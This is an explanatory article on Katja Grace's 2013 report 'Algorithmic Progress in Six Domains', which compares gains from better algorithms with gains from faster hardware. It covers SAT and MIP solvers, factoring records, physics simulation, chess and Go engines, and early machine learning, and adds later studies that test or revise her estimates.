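# Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" (2013)

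## What did the report ask, and how did it measure progress?

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), by Katja Grace, was an early attempt to measure how much algorithms had improved in several fields and to compare that improvement with the gains from hardware. A computer can get better at a task because engineers build a faster machine or because programmers find a better method. People have tracked the speed of machines closely for decades, and usually sum up the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Improvement in methods is harder to track because each field has its own records and units.

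Grace was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to her website, *Katja Grace*, she also co-founded AI Impacts, a project on questions relevant to AI forecasting. MIRI (2013) released the report on 2 August 2013, and Grace last revised it on 9 December. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved AI then makes further improvements faster. According to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), nobody took up the idea unprompted, so the institute had to commission the work.

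Grace expected that the smartest minds will one day be software. Their intelligence could then improve as quickly as the underlying algorithms, so she looked at how existing algorithms improve. She asked how fast they get better, whether progress is smooth or lumpy, whether it slows down after an early burst, and how much comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering. Lumpiness matters because a sudden jump could put one group far ahead of the rest. One way to measure such a jump, called a discontinuity, is to count the years of earlier progress it equals. If chess programs usually gain 50 rating points a year, a leap of 250 points is a five-year discontinuity. Grace described her answers as "a collection of first glances" and warned that past rates would not carry over directly to a world with more capable researchers and more money.

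Grace's main finding was that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. That means algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of all progress. Because speedups multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings or powers of ten. If faster machines make a task 100 times quicker and better algorithms make it another 10 times quicker, the algorithms have contributed half as much as the hardware.

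### The six domains

The report has one chapter for each domain.

| Domain | What the programs do | Main unit of progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Decide whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true | Time to solve a problem |
| Game playing | Play chess and Go | Rating points in chess, ranks or handicap stones in Go |
| Factoring | Split a large whole number into its prime factors | Digits in the largest number factored |
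| Physics simulation | Compute the behaviour of physical systems such as fusion plasmas | Effective computing speed |
| Operations research | Find the best plan or schedule under constraints | Time to solve a problem, or the quality of a schedule |
| Machine learning | Transcribe speech, parse and translate text, recognise images | Accuracy or error rate |

Most of the operations research chapter is about mixed integer programming (MIP), which means optimising a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines face this kind of problem when they assign crews to flights, because the number of pilots on each flight must be a whole number.

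Summaries of the report often misstate its list of domains. MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* lists mixed integer programming instead of operations research as a whole, which leaves out the scheduling data. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* also has six entries, but it counts chess and Go separately and omits physics simulation.

Grace largely chose fields "where improvement can be easily measured", which in practice meant those with regular competitions, public rating lists, record tables or an existing survey. The six are therefore a convenience sample, and they range from general tools used in many industries, such as SAT and MIP solvers, to specialized programs that play chess.

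### Separating algorithms from hardware

The report uses "algorithmic progress" to mean better performance on a task from better methods, with the computing hardware held fixed. Hardware progress means faster or cheaper computers running the same methods. In most historical records, methods and hardware changed together, so Grace had to separate their effects in whatever way the data allowed.

The cleanest approach is to run old and new programs on the same machine. The SAT competition, a contest among solvers held every year or two since 2002, comes close. Its organisers used identical processors in 2007 and 2009, so any difference in the best solving times between those contests came from the software. They switched machines in 2011, which makes the later comparison a little less clear. For mixed integer programming, Grace had a test of successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver,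 on 1,852 problems, apparently all on fixed hardware. She suggested that future researchers collect historical programs and rerun them on modern computers. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider later did this for SAT, running old solvers on a machine from 2019, and also ran new solvers on a machine from 1999. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

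For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much extra hardware improved play and subtracted that from total progress. Chess programs have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, or about 64 percent for a lead of 100. In a made-up example, suppose the best program gains 100 rating points in two years while processor speed doubles once. Algorithms would account for 40 of those points if a doubling adds 60, but for 70 if it adds only 30.

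Grace's sources on chess differ by at least that much on the value of a doubling. The remainder also includes anything else that moved the ratings, such as a change in how a rating list calculates them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, wrote that most of her estimates "require substantial amounts of judgment", and gave chess and Go as their example.

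For physics simulation, Grace used a published split between gains from hardware and gains from other causes. It came from a chart in a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy, which had one line for hardware and further lines for the other gains in several applications. Grace noted that the chart came with little explanation and that its authors apparently wanted to win support for large simulations. The accuracy of the split depends on a calculation that the chart doesn't show.

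The report gives no usable split between algorithmic and hardware gains for factoring or machine learning. Factoring records grew while the computing time used to set them grew about ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not say how much of the increase hardware explained. The machine learning chapter mostly tracks accuracy and does not adjust for faster computers. The main estimate, that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, therefore comes from fewer than six domains.

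### From a yearly cut to a halving time

Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the computation. On that definition the natural measure of speed is the halving time: the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. Grace usually gave yearly percentages instead, but the conversion is short. If solving time falls by a fraction r each year, then after t years a fraction (1 − r)^t of the original time remains. Setting that equal to one half and solving for t gives

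t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r).

For industrial and handcrafted SAT problems, Grace divided the best time on each problem in the later contest by the best time two years earlier, and the ratios averaged 0.65. The square root of 0.65 is about 0.81, so solving times fell by about 19 percent a year. With r = 0.19, the formula gives −0.693 / −0.211, so the times halved about every 3.3 years. Dividing 50 by 19 would give 2.6 years, which is too short because each year's cut applies to a time that has already shrunk. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, these solvers improved about 60 percent as fast as hardware.

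The formula works only where the data are solving times on fixed hardware. Converting Elo points, Go ranks, digits and percentages of accuracy into measures of computation requires further assumptions. In 2020, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave the difficulty of this conversion as one reason for not examining Grace's results in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage.

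### Why "speeding up" depends on the scale

Units also matter because, as Grace pointed out, progress that slows down on one scale always accelerates on some other. Chess is an example. A chess program searches a tree of possible continuations, and every extra level multiplies the number of positions it must examine. David Levy and Monty Newborn, in a 1991 book that Grace used, estimated that searching one more level takes about six times the speed. Search depth therefore grows with the logarithm of speed, so a program 36 times as fast searches two levels deeper. Experiments in the 1970s with the program Belle found that each extra level added around 200 Elo points. Together these figures imply a gain of roughly 77 points for every doubling of speed.

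If speed doubles at regular intervals, the number of positions a program examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. The straight line is an approximation, since the gain per level shrank once programs passed about 2,000 points. Go programs also gained less from each successive doubling.

Percentages mislead in a similar way. A translation program that goes from 30 to 31 percent accuracy has removed about one error in seventy, while one that goes from 90 to 91 percent has removed one in ten. A field can therefore add fewer percentage points every year and still become useful faster. Grace thought that the right scale depends on the question. She suggested that for a process of self-improvement, it is probably the scale used to measure the inputs, because the output of one round becomes the input of the next.

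Later work on language models shows that measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline, which Grace did not discuss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that displaced it. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Because this advantage grows with scale, developers who train larger Transformers each year will appear to make progress relative to an LSTM even if nobody invents anything, but will show none relative to the Transformer itself.

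### Outputs without inputs

Grace wrote that ideally one would know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but she had almost no data of that kind. Even when a chess program has a single named author, nobody knows how many hours the author spent on it, or how many of the ideas came from other people's programs and online forums. The report includes a little information about effort. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, and US Department of Defense funding for biometrics roughly doubled between 2007 and 2011, a period in which face recognition improved. Otherwise, she measured results and assumed that effort stays roughly stable over a few years, so a sudden jump probably has a cause other than a change in effort.

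That assumption is reasonable for a short jump but much weaker for a trend that lasts decades. Steady progress can come from a constant number of researchers or from a fast-growing number who each achieve less. Hernandez and Brown cite an example from hardware. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A graph of chip density alone wouldn't show that increase, and Grace's graphs have the same limitation.

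### Which problems people measure

Grace acknowledged that her sample was biased towards fast progress. Problems become famous partly because they improved quickly, and people who write surveys of progress often have a reason to make it look impressive. She therefore considered competitions better evidence than retrospective surveys, because the organisers pick the problems before anyone knows how the programs will do. She also preferred problems singled out early to those chosen after some progress. She advised readers to treat the estimates in many cases as "optimistic rather than representative", though an optimistic sample is still useful for judging how fast progress can get.

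A much broader survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), supports her. It covered 113 families of algorithms, drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. Ho and colleagues report that 30 to 43 percent of the families outpaced hardware on moderately large problems, while many others stagnated. Because the families vary so widely, according to Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, an average from a few case studies is "unlikely to be representative of the field as a whole". Even the survey's sample is somewhat biased towards success, since a family had to be important enough for a textbook author to discuss it.

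Grace also worried that, even with a perfect sample of problems, qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about, especially when developers use the measurements to steer their work. Her example was voice recognition. Researchers can easily score a system under fixed conditions, but it is much harder to measure how many everyday situations it works well in. She concluded that progress on well-defined measures will tend to overstate the progress that matters. AI benchmarks still show this pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that apparent progress in coding is stronger on well-specified tasks that automatic tests can check. But it also suggests that progress in fields with few measurements may look slower than it is, partly because consistent evaluation is hard there and partly because researchers test fewer systems on them.

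## How fast did solvers, factoring and physics simulations improve?

### SAT solvers in competition

Grace's most detailed data come from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. They contain 190,074 timings, each for one solver on one problem. Some problems came from industry, others were handcrafted, and the rest were randomly generated. Most industrial and handcrafted problems appeared in only one contest, but 189 that at least one solver could solve appeared in two consecutive contests. The 19 percent yearly cut in solving time was calculated from the ratios of later to earlier times on these 189 problems.

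The ratios of new to old solving time were spread almost evenly between zero and one, so about as many problems lost nearly all of their solving time as lost hardly any. A few took two to ten times longer than before. To get a single figure, Grace imagined a set of problems that each took one unit of time in the first contest, and calculated how long the same set would take in the next. It would take 0.65 times as long, which is the mean of the ratios. Simply adding up the solving times would have let a handful of very slow problems determine the result, because the times ranged over about six orders of magnitude.

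This averaging method is cautious. If one problem becomes ten times faster to solve and another doesn't change, the ratios of new to old times are 0.1 and 1. Their mean is 0.55, so the bundle runs 1.8 times faster, while a geometric mean of the two speedups would give 3.2. Grace noted that luck also makes her figures run low. If a solver gets lucky and finishes a problem unusually quickly, the bundle gives that problem too much weight, and the problem will probably take longer in the next contest.

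The organisers generate new random problems for every contest from the same distributions, so Grace compared 25 types of problem instead of individual problems. Roughly half of the problems have no solution, and those take a very different amount of time from the rest, which made the median time useless, so she used the 25th and 75th percentiles. The last two columns below convert the yearly reductions in time she found into halving times and compare them with hardware that doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months.

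| Problems | Yearly cut, 2007–2009 | Yearly cut, 2009–2011 | Yearly cut, all data | Halving time | Pace relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% | 3.3 years | 46–61% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% | 5.4 years | 28–37% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% | 2.0 years | 74–99% |

In her summary, Grace put the improvement at "5–15% per year, depending on the type of problem", but only one of the three overall figures in her tables falls in that range. The mismatch matters for her main estimate, that algorithms improved 50 to 100 percent as fast as hardware. At 10 percent a year, solving times halve every 6.6 years, which is only 23 to 30 percent of the pace of hardware. At 19 percent a year, the pace is roughly half that of hardware.

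Solvers improved more on harder problems. Among the industrial and handcrafted problems, times fell by 9 percent a year on those that had taken less than a second, and by 24 percent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If that pattern is real, progress on any given problem slows down as the problem gets easier. Among the random problems, the pattern was even stronger at the 25th percentile, where times on the slowest types fell to 12 percent of their earlier level in two years. Grace lists this as a 76 percent cut per year, but it works out at 65 percent. At the 75th percentile the pattern disappeared. Luck may explain part of the pattern, since a problem that went badly in one contest will usually go better in the next.

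Grace also reprinted solving times from João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who had picked problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The biggest gains came early, when solvers went from running out of time to finishing almost at once. Even in this sample, there were two problems that no solver up to 2008 solved. Grace couldn't tell what hardware Marques-Silva had used. Solvers improved much more slowly in the contests, whose organisers chose problems in advance.

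### Old solvers on new computers

Four years is a short period for measuring a trend. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) covered two decades in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They gave each solver 15 minutes per problem on 200 problems, using a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 Xeon machine. The table shows how many problems the solvers finished.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
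| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 (mean 53) | 71 to 93 (mean 80) |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 (mean 94) | 188 to 195 (mean 191) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two teams tied at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver on a team solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, which puts SAT at the top of Grace's range.

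The table also shows why it is hard to divide the gains between hardware and software. Compared with old solvers on the old computer, better hardware alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27 and better software alone raised it by 41, but the two together raised it by 138. Modern solvers seem to depend on modern machines. MapleSat19 won the main SAT contest of 2019, yet it solved the fewest problems of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for recent hardware.

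The result also depends on the starting date. Around the turn of the century, SAT solvers switched to clause learning, in which a solver that hits a dead end works out which combination of choices caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. The three old solvers in the experiment already did this. Fichte and colleagues also tested textbook programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. His basic search program, which lacks clause learning, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. His clause-learning program solved 31 on the old computer. However, the basic program solved 45 on the new computer once a preprocessor had simplified the formulas. The researchers used a single set of problems, small enough for the old computer, and warned that other sets might give different results.

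In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) repaired the code of 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly contest winners, and ran them all on the same type of machine with six sets of contest problems. Newer solvers did better on every set, with minor exceptions. Progress was slow in most years, with jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. Another came in 2016 or 2019, depending on the problem set, from a mixture of techniques.

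Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all compete in the contests or help run them, and that developers tune new solvers on old contest problems. But a 2022 solver also does better on the problems of 2002, and it is unlikely that anyone tuned it for those. The gains may be smaller outside the contests. Biere and colleagues cite an experiment on MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Contest winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better in that experiment than MiniSat, a solver first released in 2003, except on two families of problems.

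These jumps weaken Grace's claim that progress is relatively smooth on the scale of years. Her SAT data cover only three contests, and the yearly cut nearly tripled from one interval to the next. Progress looks steady over a decade or more, but a forecaster who extrapolated from two or three years without a jump would have missed the next one. However, if jumps come every three to five years, the average jump cannot be worth more than three to five years of average progress.

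### Mixed integer programming and scheduling

Progress was faster in mixed integer programming. Robert Bixby, who helped create the rival solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, ran the main test. He started with 2,791 real problems, removed duplicates, many easy problems and a few very hard ones, and ran versions of CPLEX released from 1991 to 2007 on the remaining 1,852. Grace reports that speed roughly doubled every year, which is 150 to 200 percent of the pace of hardware progress and well above her main estimate.

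Hernandez and Brown tracked CPLEX and Gurobi on a similar benchmark over 21 years and found that speed doubled every 13 months. The real gain was probably larger, because the test stopped any run that took too long, which made the older solvers look faster than they were. They said the trend looks smooth partly because it averages over many problems of different difficulty.

Individual releases improved much less evenly. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes Bixby's chart of the two solvers from 1990 to 2019, in which one new version ran almost ten times faster than the previous one, mainly because of cutting planes. A solver usually begins by ignoring the requirement for whole numbers, and may find that the best plan uses 2.5 pilots. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out such fractional answers without ruling out any valid plan. The chart labels the jump "Mining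 Theoretical Backlog" because programmers were finally using existing mathematics. Ralph Gomory, for example, had devised one important type of cut in the late 1950s. At a doubling every 13 months, a tenfold gain equals about three and a half years of progress, so this was a modest discontinuity. It also suggests that decades can pass before an insight improves performance.

How far software outpaced hardware depends on how you measure hardware progress. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the software gain in mixed-integer programming at 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, and the hardware gain at about 570,000 times between 1993 and 2015. The two are almost equal only because the hardware figure implies a doubling every 14 months, which is faster than Moore's law.

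The pace may have slowed since the early 2000s. Thorsten Koch and co-authors compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites their work and gives a total speedup of a thousandfold to a millionfold from the early 2000s to the present, with hardware and software combined. Over 25 years, that is one doubling every 15 to 30 months. Even the faster rate is below what CPLEX once gained each year from software alone. According to Ho and colleagues, Koch's team also found that hardware gains had stalled while algorithms kept advancing, so software's share of the speedup has probably grown.

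Progress stalled earlier on simpler problems. Grace cites a report that algorithms for one class of linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, had become 3,300 times faster by 2004 but barely improved between then and 2011.

The scheduling data can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement. The University of Nottingham keeps a table of published results on 48 employee scheduling problems, where a program assigns staff to shifts and gets penalty points for a poor roster. The table covers 16 algorithms over nine years, but it has no results for most combinations of algorithm and problem. The researchers also used different computers, and many of them cared more about handling a wide range of problems than about getting a low score. Grace plotted the best score so far on each problem. Some lines fell and others stayed flat, usually because the problem had only two results and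 the later one was worse.

### Factoring

Grace reported that the factoring record had grown from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. Her summary gives this rate for "the last two decades", but an increase of 202 digits would take nearly 37 years at that rate. Her record was also out of date, since a team had factored a 232-digit number in December 2009, according to *Integer Factoring Records*, a list from the French computer science laboratory LORIA.

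Processor time grew ten-thousand-fold after 1990, almost exactly as much as hardware speed would grow in twenty years if it doubled every 18 months. The records therefore show roughly how many digits people could factor in a fixed period with the computers of the day. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, one would need to know how many digits the methods of 1990 could have factored with the extra computation.

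The record soon fell behind the trend in digits. At a gain of 5.5 digits a year, it would have grown from 232 digits in late 2009 to about 324 by September 2026. The next record in LORIA's list came only in December 2019, with 240 digits, followed by 250 digits in February 2020. More than six years later, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*).

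Sixteen days after that, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 using the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis published the two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The number is 896 bits long, or 270 decimal digits. It was still the public record on 1 December 2026, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?*. The record had grown by only 2.3 digits a year since 2009.

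This slowdown is weak evidence about algorithms, because every extra digit multiplies the work. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 250-digit record, told Hall (2026), in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. At that rate, the 38 digits gained since 2009 required about 65 times more computation, while the 92 digits of the old trend would have required nearly 25,000 times more. Hardware whose performance doubles every two years improves about 330-fold over the same period. People could probably have set larger records if they had been willing to pay for them. Factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, or the work of one processor core for 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

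All records since 2009 have used the same basic method, the number field sieve. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the advances of 2026 to versions of this method that run on GPUs, and describes those advances as faster engineering. This work is hard to classify as hardware or algorithmic progress, since the new code is useless without the new chips. A clearer algorithmic gain came in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, which have about 309 digits.

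### Physics simulation

The evidence for physics is the thinnest. In the fusion chart from the 2004 report to the US Department of Energy, gains from better methods were about as large as gains from hardware. Grace added one example from the same report, on simulations that model a magnet as a grid of tiny interacting spins and sample their arrangements at random. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations by a factor of a thousand, and better algorithms by a further factor of ten million. Given the report's purpose, both cases are probably near the upper end of what algorithms achieved in physics.

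### Are these domains typical?

The table makes the results comparable by dividing the number of doublings from algorithms by the number from hardware. It omits factoring and scheduling because nobody has a usable split between algorithmic and hardware gains for them.

| Case | Period | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, contest problems | 2007–2011 | 28–99% |
| SAT, old and new computers | 1999–2019 | About 100% |
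| Mixed integer programming, CPLEX | 1991–2007 | 150–200% |
| Linear programming, one class | Until 2004 | 110% |
| Linear programming, one production plan | 1988–2003 | 154% |
| Fusion simulation | Until 2004 | About 100% |
| Magnet simulation | 1970–1995 | 233% |

The ratio is lowest where contest organisers chose the problems in advance, and highest where someone picked an example to show rapid progress. The production plan is a well-known example of the second kind. The mathematician Martin Grötschel said that it would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president relied on this one case to support the claim that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from hardware in many areas. Sherry and Thompson criticise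 the council for this in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*.

In the final version of their survey of 113 algorithm families, Thompson and Sherry counted the steps each algorithm needs in the worst case. One family, for example, finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needs about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and a method from 1982 needs about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps. No further improvement on this measure is possible, because a program has to read every number.

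Progress varied widely across the families. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14 percent became faster by more than 1,000 percent a year. The median family gained 6 percent a year in speed on inputs of a thousand items, 15 percent on a million and 28 percent on a billion. By the same measure, SAT solvers gained about 23 percent a year on Grace's industrial and handcrafted problems, close to the median for large inputs. MIP solvers gained about 100 percent a year, far above the median but well below the fastest families.

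This comparison has a serious weakness, because the survey's method would have missed the progress Grace measured in SAT and MIP. Every known algorithm for these problems still takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, and Thompson and Sherry count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. The solvers got better at the problems people use them to solve, and some of the families that look stagnant in the survey may have improved in the same way.

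Progress also looks less smooth in Thompson and Sherry's survey, which found "large, but infrequent improvements", with an average of only 1.44 per family after the first algorithm. Their method exaggerates the steps because it ignores any tuning that leaves the worst case unchanged. Solvers also differ from textbook algorithms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that a modern solver combines many techniques, and that no single one accounts for its gains. A jump in one technique helps some problems and not others, so an average over a large benchmark rises more steadily than any of its parts. The smooth curves in Grace's report are therefore better evidence about large programs with many components than about algorithms in general.

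## How fast did chess, Go and machine learning improve?

### Chess ratings and faster hardware

Chess programs combine many techniques, and Grace estimated that their ratings rose steadily, by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The steadiest figures came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rates programs by playing them against one another. The top rating on its list rose about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. An older estimate by L. Stephen Coles, which starts in 1960, was about 40 points a year.

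In her summary, Grace attributes roughly half of this gain to hardware. That share depends on how many points a doubling of speed adds, and estimates differ. The Belle experiments of the 1970s imply 77 points. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, or about 60 per doubling. Members of chess forums also usually say 60.

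In 2008, the SSDF doubled the processor speed of its test computers, quadrupled the number of processor cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points, or 40 per doubling if we count the upgrade as three doublings of computing power. However, tests of the chess engine Rybka suggested that each doubling of processors adds 30 to 60 points and a 64-bit system adds about 30, so the doubling of speed would account for at most 30 of the 120 points.

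The table applies each estimate to a gain of 50 points a year, with hardware doubling every 18 to 24 months.

| Basis of the estimate | Points per doubling | Points a year from hardware | Share left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle experiments | 77 | 39–51 | 0–23% |
| Deep Blue team, forum lore | 60 | 30–40 | 20–40% |
| SSDF upgrade as three doublings | 40 | 20–27 | 47–60% |
| SSDF upgrade, processor speed alone | 0–30 | 0–20 | 60–100% |

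If hardware and algorithms contributed equally, each doubling of hardware speed must have added 38 to 50 points, which is near the middle of the estimates. But the evidence is also consistent with algorithms contributing a fifth of the gain, or four fifths. Grace rejected the lowest values for the algorithms' share. Levy and Newborn had argued that hardware alone explained the rise in ratings from 1978 to 1989, but she found it implausible that software hadn't improved in eleven years. She also had a direct comparison for a later period. Komodo, a top engine in 2013, was 256 points stronger than the best engine of 2006 on the same number of processors, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone.

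Thompson and colleagues attributed much more of the improvement to hardware. They collected data on 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. This is probably an upper limit on hardware's contribution, because programmers were improving their methods over the same decades and some of the gains attributed to hardware came from their work.

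### The jump of 2008

Almost all the progress on the chess rating lists between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump at the end of 2008. On the SSDF list, a new version of Rybka took the lead just as the SSDF moved to faster computers. Two other lists kept the same hardware and also recorded a large jump, so the new version, Deep Rybka 3, must have been much better. The average program gained 120 points from the SSDF's faster computers, which is roughly how much bigger the SSDF's jump was than the other two.

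AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measured the SSDF jump as a four-year discontinuity and found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The new computers contributed more than two years of progress, at 50 points a year, so software accounts for only part of the jump.

The lists are also unreliable over short periods. On one of them, all the leading engines lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The engines can't have become weaker, since the old programs still existed, so the organisers had probably changed how they calculated ratings.

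### Old and new engines at equal strength

A better way to separate software from hardware is to measure how much computation one engine needs to play as well as another. Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. He limited the number of positions it could examine, then worked out which old processor could have examined that many. On a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 would have reached 2,850 points, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms improved play as much as up to ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times more computation. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines.

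Hippke (2021) then tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, running an old engine on a modern computer. He first chose Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so he couldn't calculate the gap in strength. He compared two versions of Stockfish instead. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running the engine.

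Algorithms contributed five doublings and hardware three. The contribution from algorithms was therefore about 167 percent of that from hardware, well above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent. The computation needed for a given strength halved every 1.6 years.

Hippke also made the comparison in Elo points. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computation. The whole gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences because Stockfish plays only against itself. He concluded that algorithms accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the gain. All his games lasted 30 seconds or less, and he expected but did not test that the result would hold in slower games. He also studied only one family of engines, which was already among the strongest.

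The 379 points average about 47 a year, so the standstill Grace saw after 2008 didn't last. In 2013, the developer of Houdini, then the leading engine, told an interviewer that he owed much to open-source programs such as Stockfish. Grace looked for a burst of progress from this sharing of ideas and found none in the ratings. Stockfish is itself open source, and its later gains make sharing look more useful than it did then, though they only restored the old pace.

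### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, usually one for each rank of difference. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Until 2000, the winning program in the Ing Cup, an annual computer contest, played strong teenagers with a large handicap. The handicap programs needed fell by slightly less than a stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall in three other years. From 2009 to 2013, the program Zen gained nearly one rank a year on a public Go server.

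In tests of three Go programs, doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less. Neighbouring ranks on the European Go Federation's scale are 100 points apart, so improving by a stone a year means gaining about 100 points a year. Hardware that doubles every 18 to 24 months would account for 50 to 67 of those points. That leaves a third to a half of the improvement, and this share grows as each doubling adds fewer points, so Grace's estimate of about half is reasonable. The estimate is no more precise than the one for chess, because programs on the server ran on whatever computers their owners had, and the owners often used better ones for important tournaments.

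In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. This was not clearly a break in the trend, because AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than earlier programs. Thompson and colleagues estimated that it used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Across 104 results, they found that ten times more computing power went with 246 more Elo points. The computing power behind Go programs had doubled every year since 1990, twice as fast as Moore's law, because developers also used bigger machines. That growth alone would add about 74 points a year, compared with an average gain of 84 since the 1970s.

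These figures suggest that hardware explains a good part of AlphaGo's strength, but they can't show whether AlphaGo broke the trend. Thompson and colleagues did not test this, and their Go data are widely scattered. Computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation, and a typical program was about 400 points above or below the fitted line. That is nearly five years of progress, so an improvement of that size at fixed hardware would not stand out. The hardware count also includes only the machines that played the match, not the computation used to train AlphaGo.

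AlphaGo's successors soon needed less computation to train. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero, from a year earlier, with one-eighth of the computation.

### Machine learning as it looked in 2013

For machine learning, Grace recorded only programs' accuracy, so her figures combine the effects of better methods, faster computers and more data. She concluded that progress in percentage accuracy was "steeply diminishing" in many areas, although it had recently sped up on some vision tasks.

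The reported accuracy of parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from between 60 and 77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but had reached only 93.2 percent by 2008. The tests differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable. The later improvement looks better if we count errors, since the programs of 2008 made about a third fewer than those of 1992.

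The speech recognition researcher Roger K. Moore thought programs were approaching a limit at which they would still get 20 to 50 percent of the words in a conversation wrong. For news broadcasts, the error rate fell by the same amount each time the training data doubled. Moore calculated that at that rate, perfect transcription would require training on between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings.

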